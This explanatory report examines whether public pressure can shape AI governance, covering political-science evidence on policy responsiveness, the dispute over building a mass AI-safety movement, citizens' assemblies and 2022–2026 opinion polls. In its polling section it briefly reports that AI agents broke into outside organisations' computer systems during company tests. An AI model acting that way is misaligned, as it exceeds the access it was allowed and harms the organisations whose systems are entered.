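# Public Opinion as a Lever for AI Governance

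## The argument and the four steps it depends on

AI governance is the body of laws, treaties, market requirements and shared norms that determine how people may build and use artificial intelligence. People worried about AI's dangers have mostly tried to shape these rules from the inside, as staff at AI companies, as officials or as advisers to officials. Some campaigners now want ordinary citizens to do more to shape them. At their most ambitious, these campaigners hope public pressure can establish a standard, meaning a rule on how people may build or use AI, whatever its legal form. Elected governments would adopt the standard, and authoritarian governments and competing companies would then have to respect it too.

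The argument starts from competition. Several companies are building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and each expects the others not to wait. A company that holds a model back for six months of extra testing loses customers, investors and staff, while everyone shares the added safety. Governments face the same problem, since a country that slows its own laboratories may only hand the lead to another. Every competitor might therefore prefer that all of them be careful, but none gains by being careful alone. Good intentions do not help much, because a competitor that acts on them falls behind.

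Pressure on all the competitors at once could help, if it came from people who aren't trying to win. Citizens are the obvious candidates. An existential disaster from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, would harm people in Shanghai and Ohio alike, and very few of them would share in the winner's rewards. If people in every competing country demand the same limits, each government can accept those limits without falling behind the others.

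That premise is weaker than it looks because citizens are not wholly outside the race. Some have jobs or pensions that depend on the companies, and many would like their own country to come first. A public that fears foreign AI more than domestic AI may push its government to go faster.

Campaigners have made parts of this argument. Felix de Simone is an organising director at PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI. Interviewed for Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he described all frontier companies as "participants in the same race to the bottom". The same article includes a passage by researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. They wrote that movements could be critical in pressing companies and policymakers to show the caution that the public wants.

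Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give the fullest account of the mechanism: campaigners mobilise receptive parts of the public, AI rises among the issues that people think important, and politicians then face a "policy demand" for measures that reduce the risk. But they claim that policymakers respond to the public in democratic countries, and even there they add the qualification "at least in critical constituencies". They do not extend the claim to authoritarian states, and neither do the campaigners in Transformer's article. The whole chain, from worried citizens to obedient foreign rivals, has no single author as far as one can tell. It is a reconstruction of what would have to be true for the ambitious version of the hope to succeed:

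1. People come to care about AI enough to act on it.
2. Elected governments act.
3. Authoritarian governments act.
4. Rivals comply.

If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given that the previous ones held, all four would have about a 24% chance of holding (0.7⁴). This calculation understates the argument a little, because partial success is worth something. A strict law in a country that hosts several of the leading AI companies would matter even if no authoritarian government acted. The steps also don't have to happen in order. Chinese citizens could press their government before the US government acts.

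Each step needs its own kind of evidence. A poll in which most people say they worry about AI is weak evidence that they care in the sense the argument requires. Stronger evidence would be a rise in AI's rank among the problems people name without prompting, followed by votes, complaints or boycotts. Years of heavy news coverage without such a rise would count against this step.

For elected governments, it is hard to show that public pressure caused a law, because a law that passes after a campaign may have been on its way already. The evidence is persuasive when officials resisted a rule, pressure rose, and the same officials gave way, preferably with minutes or memoirs that connect their change of position to the pressure. If leaders answer a popular demand with only a speech, or with a statute that nobody enforces, the step has failed.

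Unelected governments also sometimes act to satisfy or pre-empt public complaints, which political scientists call authoritarian responsiveness. The test of public influence is whether such a government gives up something it wanted. If it grants the demands that already suited its plans and censors the rest, public pressure had little influence on its policy.

Rivals are the competing states or companies that would gain by ignoring a standard others keep. Their compliance is informative only where cheating would have benefited them. For example, a state concedes nothing by renouncing a weapon it never meant to build. Secret programmes, or companies moving their laboratories abroad to escape a rule, would be evidence against this step.

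### Opinion, salience and mobilisation

Much confusion about public pressure comes from treating public opinion, salience and mobilisation as the same thing. Public opinion is the distribution of views in a population, which researchers usually measure by survey. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Mobilisation turns opinion into action, such as votes, protests, petitions, boycotts or complaints. De Simone was describing mobilisation when he told Transformer that a pause is already popular with Americans and that his organisation's job is to channel that popularity into action.

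An invented example shows why the difference matters. In a district with 100,000 voters, 80% favour a law that requires independent tests of AI models before release, and 20% oppose it. Of the 80,000 supporters, 1%, or 800 people, would switch their vote over the issue. The 20,000 opponents include people who work for AI companies or invest in them, and 5% of the opponents, or 1,000 people, would switch. A candidate who backs the law therefore loses 200 votes on balance, even though 80% of voters agree with her. Any money that opponents gave to the other side would make her position worse. If a scandal then raised the share of supporters who would switch from 1% to 3%, she would gain 2,400 votes and lose 1,000, even though opinion was still split 80 to 20.

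AI may resemble the first half of this example. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI, but that survey respondents rank AI low compared with other problems. They argue that elites and institutions settle the outcome when salience is low, so they want campaigners to work on salience first.

### How far elected governments follow opinion

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether policy in democracies follows what the public wants. Most of the best-known evidence is American. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in Americans' policy preferences between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. They found considerable agreement, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also judged that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy and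 affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they cautioned against concluding that responsiveness pervades American politics. Responsiveness here means the degree to which policy changes because opinion or pressure changed.

Other researchers have found that salience has the same effect. Burstein reviewed the published research and concluded that opinion affects policy substantially, and that salience strengthens this effect. In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), the political scientist Martin Gilens notes that Alan Monroe, using a different method, also found a closer match between policy and preferences on issues the public thought more important.

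Large shifts of opinion are rare, however. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) examined 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once. On 58% of them, opinion moved by less than six percentage points. Of the 556 significant changes, only 13% were 20 points or more, and those usually took many years. A campaign that has to reverse majority opinion therefore depends on an unusual event, while stable opinion helps a campaign that starts with a majority and has to raise salience.

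Policy and public opinion could move together because policy follows some third party whose wishes happen to resemble the public's, and none of this evidence rules that out. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, tried to separate the influences. They assembled 1,779 cases from 1981 to 2002 in which a national survey had asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. For each case they estimated support among people with median incomes, their "average citizens", and among people at the 90th income percentile, their stand-in for the economic elite. They then checked whether the change took place within four years.

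They also scored the position of powerful interest groups on each proposal:

alignment = ln(strong supporters + ½ mild supporters + 1) − ln(strong opponents + ½ mild opponents + 1)

Because of the logarithm, an eleventh group on one side adds less than a second one does. Each of the three measures predicted policy on its own, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. With all three in one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. A proposal had about an 18% chance of becoming policy when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance stayed near 30% whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens were in favour.

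Many journalists took this to mean that the United States is an oligarchy. Several political scientists replied that the method could not support that conclusion, because middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences is 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir (2015) tested how such a correlation affects the estimates by running the same kind of regression on artificial data in which he had fixed the influence of the middle-income group. When he set that group's true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the regression still estimated it at practically zero in over a fifth of the trials. He also noted that the full model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, a limit that Gilens and Page had acknowledged.

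In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 cases and found that majorities of the middle and of the rich agreed in 1,594 of them, or 89.6%. In the remaining 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a split of 53% to 47% that could easily be chance. But a change that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, against 26% for a change that only the middle favoured. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, added that even where the two groups differ in how strongly they support proposals, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the rich.

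These replies considerably weaken the claim that the rich dominate, but they are weaker evidence that the middle has influence. Of all 1,779 proposals, 588 became policy, or about a third. By a rough calculation, if the 185 disputed proposals had passed at that rate regardless of who wanted them, the middle would have won about 97, because most proposals fail and the middle more often opposed the change. It actually won 87, or 47%. That result is compatible with a government that listens a little to both groups and with one that ignores the middle.

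Gilens and Page also found that policy change is hard to get even when a large majority wants it, and this finding does not depend on the dispute. Proposals with narrow majority support became policy about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support about 43%. Bashir recalculated the figure for strong support by income and got 47% for the middle and 52% for the affluent, so the rich face the same obstacle. Elsewhere, too, policy often differs from what the majority wants. *Responding to whom?*, an experimental study of political responsiveness, cites Lax and Phillips, who found that policy in the American states agreed with the majority about half the time, and Rasmussen and colleagues, who put the figure for Europe at 63%. This strong bias towards the status quo gives citizens who defend an existing rule on AI an advantage over those who ask for a new one.

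None of these figures directly measures the influence of mobilised citizens. Gilens and Page used average citizens' answers to pollsters, which record opinion before anyone has acted on it. The closest their data comes to mobilisation is the positions of mass-membership groups, such as labour unions and the National Rifle Association. When they separated these from business groups, the membership groups had a coefficient of 0.24 and the business groups 0.43, both clearly above zero. Group for group, they were about equally influential, and business had the larger total effect mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in a typical dispute. This is fairly encouraging for campaigners, though unions and gun owners' associations are large, permanent organisations. In 2024 Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, said her group's protests were often very small, because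 people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

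## The dispute over a mass movement on AI

Some people who share Elmore's fears about AI think campaigners should not build a mass movement. They prefer an inside strategy of persuading officials and experts directly. Elmore's protests are part of an outside strategy of building public pressure on those officials. One organisation can do both, but some insiders think a clumsy outside campaign would damage their work.

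### The case for going to the public

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 essay, insiders avoided public attention partly for fear of starting a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The race started anyway. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a fairly light bill that would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits from developers of the largest models. Several leading AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Advocates who had hoped moderate rules would win the industry's acceptance began to doubt that moderation helped.

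The industry also has far more money. Leading the Future has reportedly raised more than $75 million, according to Transformer. It is a network of super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than 15 countries, has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. It is a separate organisation from Elmore's PauseAI US.

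Campaigners conclude that they need voters because they will never outspend the companies. Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI and that whichever organised constituencies turn up will shape the law. PauseAI draws the same conclusion from experience. At a conference it held in the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI takes this as proof that a politician can accept its argument and still have no reason to act on it. That may be right, but Bricmont may also have been politely declining.

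Supporters of a mass movement on AI disagree about what it should focus on. PauseAI organises around catastrophic risk and a single demand, a pause under an international treaty. Transformer's essay favours a wider coalition of workers, parents and people who live near data centres, because existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, a media project for general audiences, told Transformer that campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination."

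### What the campaigns do

Most of the work is ordinary organising. PauseAI trains volunteers, starts local groups and runs an online tool that lets a supporter email a representative in under a minute. Its campaign around the AI summit in India involved twelve national groups and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. ControlAI, another campaign group, briefs parliamentarians directly. The eight-week Frame Fellowship trains video creators on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram to talk about AI risk.

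Crowds at AI protests are still small. PauseAI's London march in February 2026, which the group calls the largest AI safety protest so far, drew about 300 people. A month later, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, by Transformer's estimate.

Petitions have reached many more people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence statement. The statement, set out in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would measure the buy-in. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence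 quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among the first signatories. The institute claimed over 15,000 signatures by the end of launch day, and its website showed 134,015 by June 2026.

Signing takes almost no effort, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people would change their vote. The signers' identities may matter more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed alongside Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Their signatures are elite cues, meaning signals from politicians, experts or parties that people use to decide what view to take. These cues reach people who otherwise trust very different sources.

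### Leicht's objections and the replies

Anton Leicht makes the most detailed case against building a mass movement on AI in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants governments to take catastrophic risk seriously, but he expects funders and safety organisations to do more harm than good if they deliberately build a movement.

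Leicht first argues that nobody yet knows which safety rules will work, so good advocates keep changing their requests, whereas people who join a movement for a specific demand often see a change as betrayal. A movement that had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be defending an unworkable demand. PauseAI answers that a crowd needs one clear demand, that specialists can write the laws, and that a constituency for a pause will help any serious safety bill. The last claim seems right for bills that are steps towards a pause, but it is less convincing for bills that replace one, because supporters who wanted a halt may see an audit requirement as a defeat. Leicht also argues that politicians need to connect a particular vote with a reward, and that if voters only want "regulation", a useless law will satisfy them as well as a good one.

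Leicht also thinks a safety movement has no way to measure its progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to speed limits without losing supporters, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Climate activism is the usual counterexample, since it became a mass movement about a largely future harm. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that otherwise sides with the insiders, accepts this as a good point. But climate campaigners can point to temperature and emissions records, so the comparison only partly answers Leicht's worry.

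Much of Leicht's essay is about losing control of the message. Most people who dislike AI do so because of jobs, the environment, inequality or distrust of technology companies, and a movement large enough to matter would consist mainly of them. Leicht expects these other grievances to take over when safety leaders fail to offer people something simple to demand. PauseAI has a charter and can withdraw its brand licence from any national group that strays, but it has no such control over the much larger number of people who are angry about AI and never joined.

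In *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026), a supporter of a pause replied that an anti-AI movement is happening whether Leicht likes it or not, so people worried about extinction should join and steer it. Leicht agreed that the movement is happening but disagreed about steering it. He argued that safety advocates could discredit their own position by attaching it to a populist cause, yet have too little influence to set that cause's demands. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), he gave the example of people who want AI out of workplaces because they fear for their jobs. They would not much object if companies stopped selling AI agents but kept building stronger ones for internal use, which is close to the worst outcome for someone who fears losing control of AI.

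One bill offers a little evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), presented a halt to data centre construction as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Leicht had predicted that a populist pause would leave out export controls, which safety advocates consider essential, but a reader of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* pointed out that the bill would ban the export of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* judges the text more scattershot than Sanders's statements on AI safety. The bill shows that a populist proposal can reflect fears of extinction, but its sponsors have not yet had to bargain over what to give up.

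Leicht also worries about astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks this happened partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. Senators treat the people who call them as a sample of a wider mood. If one angry voter in a hundred calls without prompting, 5,000 calls imply 500,000 angry voters. If an organisation has prompted one in five to call, they imply only 25,000. Movement builders reply that votes count whoever prompted them, which is true of people who would switch their vote. But Leicht's point is about the people who didn't call, whose anger the senator infers from those who did, and there he seems to be right.

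Leicht also fears guilt by association. Radical protesters can help more moderate groups when the public can tell them apart, but AI safety groups often share funders, and few outsiders know the differences between them. Events have given him some support. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he had called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer's essay argues that organising gives angry people a lawful outlet, and that decades of climate activism have brought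 less violence than one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. But reporters still connected PauseAI to the suspect despite the thin link between them, roughly as Leicht had predicted.

Leicht expects a fairly populist election in 2028, which would make it easier for more popular causes to take over a safety movement. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* also warns of party polarisation. If one party becomes pro-safety and the other anti-safety, advocates lose the second party's help, and the first party's ideology limits which concerns are considered. The essay concedes that AI had become politicised before anyone built a movement. PauseAI tries to stay non-partisan, and the range of signatories to the superintelligence statement shows that cross-party appeal is possible, though it takes effort. One reader of Transformer warned that the publication's plan for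 a broad coalition would divide the parties unless campaigners courted the populist right as well as the left.

Leicht wants many small groups, each speaking for a narrow constituency, instead of a mass movement. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to capture than a movement, but the laws they win are narrow, and it is difficult to see how laws on copyright or abusive images would together limit frontier AI.

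### Experts or citizens' assemblies

If a movement is risky and narrow groups win too little, advocates could concentrate on policymakers and experts. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* leans toward this approach because voters struggle to care about remote and technical risks, and lobbying is faster than changing the public's mind. It notes that officials have dealt with biological weapons and asteroids without popular demand. These examples make the approach look easier than it would be for AI, since no industry stood to gain from an asteroid impact. The essay also cites two AI policies that voters seemed to have little influence on, export controls and President Biden's executive order, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

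Leicht had better evidence by 2026. He told ChinaTalk that banks, alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, had contacted the US Treasury, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then became closely involved in AI policy. The administration had promised to leave AI alone but intervened after senior officials became frightened, and by his account public pressure played little part.

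Insiders also worry that public pressure produces crude rules. Leicht thinks the worst dangers, such as theft of a model or loss of control over it, arise with models that companies use only internally. A law that adds many safeguards to the AI products people can buy would look strict without addressing those dangers, and it might push more development out of sight. Yet he finds similar faults in the policy that frightened officials made, so keeping the public out does not guarantee good rules. Early access to a model like Mythos lets defenders repair software before attackers can exploit it, but nobody can stockpile vaccines against every pathogen a future model might help design.

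Citizens' assemblies are meant to involve the public in a more considered way. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, adjust the group to resemble the population, give them time with experts and ask for recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and drew a panel of 60. The panel met over three weekends between February and April. According to the Innovation in Politics Institute (2024), its task was to help shape a European vision for AI, not to debate any particular law.

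The panel produced nine messages. In the first, the citizens asked for AI to assist workers without replacing them (*Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, 2024). They also wanted an ambitious European strategy for rolling out AI (Missions Publiques, *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). This is discouraging for campaigners who expect informed citizens to demand a halt.

The panel presented its nine messages to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024. The European Parliament had already passed the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in March. Press Club Brussels noted a gap between the Act and the citizens' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. No law or policy appears to have changed because of the panel. Missions Publiques describes the messages as a general direction rather than specific measures, so officials could agree with all of them without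 acting.

An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 was more specific. Its 40 members made 20 proposals, which the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out alongside a survey of 734 residents. More assemblies may follow, as an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* shows that a British petition for an assembly closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, which suggests voters are less keen. An assembly can tell a government what citizens would want after careful thought, but the government faces no consequences for ignoring it unless other people care enough to object.

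### Which disagreements history can test

Historical evidence cannot settle two of the questions in this dispute. The first is which side is right about the technology. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that the race will end in extinction, so it treats anything short of a global pause as inadequate. Leicht thinks AI development is going fairly well, so in his view a pause puts more at risk. The second question is whether citizens are entitled to a say over a danger of this size even if they would use it badly.

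Much of the argument rests on factual claims about how campaigns work, which can be tested against past and current cases. Scientists and the public both opposed nuclear testing, so that case can show whether governments gave way to expert advice, to public pressure or to neither. The nuclear freeze movement united very different people behind one simple demand, and Leicht says an AI safety movement could not sustain such a coalition. The European public largely got its way in resisting genetically modified crops, so the rules that followed can be used to check his fear of crude regulation. In Britain, ControlAI has focused on briefing members of parliament, and its results help show how much briefings can achieve without a large movement behind them. American politics since 2025 offers the most direct test of polarisation, because candidates have begun to campaign on AI and the parties have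 had to choose positions.

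## What the public thinks about AI risk

American surveys offer the best evidence on whether people care enough about AI to act on it, because they include some of the longest series of repeated questions. By late 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and wanted companies to develop it more slowly. Far fewer seem to have considered it one of the country's most important problems.

### Worry since 2022

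Most of the rise in concern came soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, even though AI has become far more capable. The latest figure comes from Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

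In annual surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

Majorities also think AI is moving too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In a January poll of 1,005 registered voters by Fox News (2026), six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly. In another Fox News poll in May, nearly eight in ten of 1,002 voters said it was extremely or very urgent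 for the federal government to address AI regulation.

Many people also fear an existential disaster, but it is hard to tell whether this fear has grown. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023), while 22% disagreed and 17% were undecided (Tech Newsday, *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats*, 2023). In September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and only 2% gave no answer (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The drop in undecided people could account for nearly all of the 12-point difference. Among people who took a side, the worried share was 73% in 2023 (61 out of 83) and 74% in 2026 (73 out of 98). The polls also asked different questions, and a person can be somewhat concerned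 about a disaster that she thinks very unlikely.

### After the hacking incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Campaigners might have expected this news to change many minds.

General attitudes barely changed. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little different from the March result. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was advancing "too fast", almost the same as the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which reports a survey from February.

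These comparisons are weaker evidence about the fear of losing control of AI, because someone could find the break-ins alarming without expecting AI to make their own daily life worse. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll of 18 to 21 September, also provides some evidence that concern is growing.

Even after the incidents, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar result from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

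### How AI ranks against other issues

None of these questions measures salience, but Blue Rose Research, a polling firm run by the Democratic strategist David Shor, has tried to measure it directly. In slides the firm published early in 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research, 2026). In March, AI ranked 30th out of 40 and was still the fastest riser (Blue Rose Research, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, 2026). The firm has people repeatedly choose the most important issue facing America from short lists, then builds the ranking from their choices. This gives a finer ranking than asking for a single top issue, because most of the 40 would then score close to zero.

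Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* made the same firm's polling sound more dramatic by reporting that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Both descriptions can be true if all four issues rank fairly low.

AI ranks lower when people name issues themselves instead of choosing from a list. In February 2026, pollsters asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy led with 29%, followed by immigration with 17% (Napolitan News Service, *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters*, 2026). The results listed climate separately at only 1% and didn't list AI at all. Some voters worried about AI and jobs may have been counted under "economy", but this is still a poor result on the measure that matters most for the first step. These rankings all predate the summer's incidents,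 so AI may have climbed since.

Asking people about their fears gives a very different impression from asking them to rank issues by importance. In April 2026, Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults how afraid they were of many possible harms. Harm from AI to politics came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and harm from AI to the economy came seventh, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey. But respondents could be afraid of everything on the list, whereas an issue can only rise in a ranking of importance if another falls. Chapman also hadn't included questions specifically about AI before, so AI's appearance in the top ten doesn't show that fear of it had increased.

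AI might matter more to people if they expected it to hurt them personally. In Gallup's survey with Bentley, 79% thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap in earlier American and British surveys. The gap may be closing, since the share of workers worried about their own jobs in Saad's report rose seven points in a year. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work (Konduparty, 2026).

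Opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, has moved much faster than opinion on AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one from June and July. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Of the roughly 1,300 people in each survey, 1,241 took part in both, so the rise in opposition mostly reflects people changing their answers. The hacking incidents are unlikely to have caused the rise, because news of them had barely begun when fieldwork ended on 19 July.

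### Party, age and use of AI

Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, reversing the position in 2023. That year, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2026 the figures were 49% and 56%. The national average stayed flat because the two shifts nearly cancelled out. The shifts came mainly from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Concern among people nearer the centre hardly changed. This looks like the start of the polarisation that insiders fear a mass movement would cause, although there has been no mass movement.

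The size of the partisan gap depends on what pollsters ask. In the Fox News poll from May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The parties differ more over how serious the risks of AI are, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling them very serious in a YouGov poll. The Associated Press reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

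Survey results are less consistent on age. Several surveys show young adults becoming more negative about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 47% in 2025 (Tynes, 2026) and 55% in 2026, which only brought them level with most older groups. In Annenberg's survey from June and July, young adults were the most pessimistic group, with 47% of people aged 18 to 29 expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60.

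Fox News found the opposite in May, when 69% of voters under 30 considered AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap. If about 150 of the 1,002 voters were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be around eight points. Young people aren't simply less keen on regulation either, because 74% of Annenberg's youngest group said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of the oldest.

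The surveys cover different populations. Fox News interviews registered voters, and young people who register may differ from those who don't. Timing may also matter for the question about speed, since older voters were more likely to tell Fox News "too fast" in January, but younger adults were more worried by the time of the AP-NORC poll. Fox News also asked about the use of AI, which many young people find helpful, whereas AP-NORC asked about its development. These explanations are guesses, and CBS News found in September that views did not closely follow age. A campaign that assumed young people were its natural base would be relying only on the surveys that support that assumption.

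People who use AI more are generally less worried about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Experience may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. But young adults use AI more than the oldest adults and still expect more harm.

### How the question changes the answer

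Pollsters surveying the same public can find either a majority worried about AI or a majority with balanced views, depending on whether they offer a middle option. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good or more good than harm. Gallup also let people answer that it does equal amounts of harm and good, and Annenberg let them answer that its positive and negative effects would be equal.

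| Poll | Mostly harmful | Equal | Mostly good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 53% | not offered | 34% | 13% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | not reported |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |

If the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls had differed only in Gallup's middle option, "equal harm and good", then of the 52% of Gallup respondents who chose it, removing it would have moved 14 points to "more harm", 25 to "more good" and 13 to no opinion. People in the middle would have leaned towards good by almost two to one, yet the headline would have changed from "most Americans see equal harm and good" to "most Americans expect more harm than good".

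The Quinnipiac and Gallup polls also asked about different things. Quinnipiac asked about AI's future effects on people's daily lives, and Gallup asked about its effects on society in general. Leaving out a neutral answer doesn't always produce a worried majority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% expected it to be more harmful.

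Support for a pause, which PauseAI US claims is already popular, also depends on how the question is asked. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until safety is proven. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Evidently, many people who would accept a pause prefer something milder. Campaigners can fairly cite the Future of Life Institute figure if the choice is between a pause and nothing. But a legislature will almost always have a milder bill available, so Quinnipiac's 30% is probably a better guide to how much pressure there is for a pause in particular.

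### Other democracies

Public opinion elsewhere looks broadly similar, though few series go back far enough to show a trend. Dreksler and colleagues cite surveys from 2023 in which 49% of Americans and 48% of Britons thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Ipsos (2026) covered 28 countries, not all of them democracies, and found that people in 17 of them had become less likely than a year earlier to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that 41% of people were afraid of AI, but between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each of its questions about the technology.

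### How firm these views are

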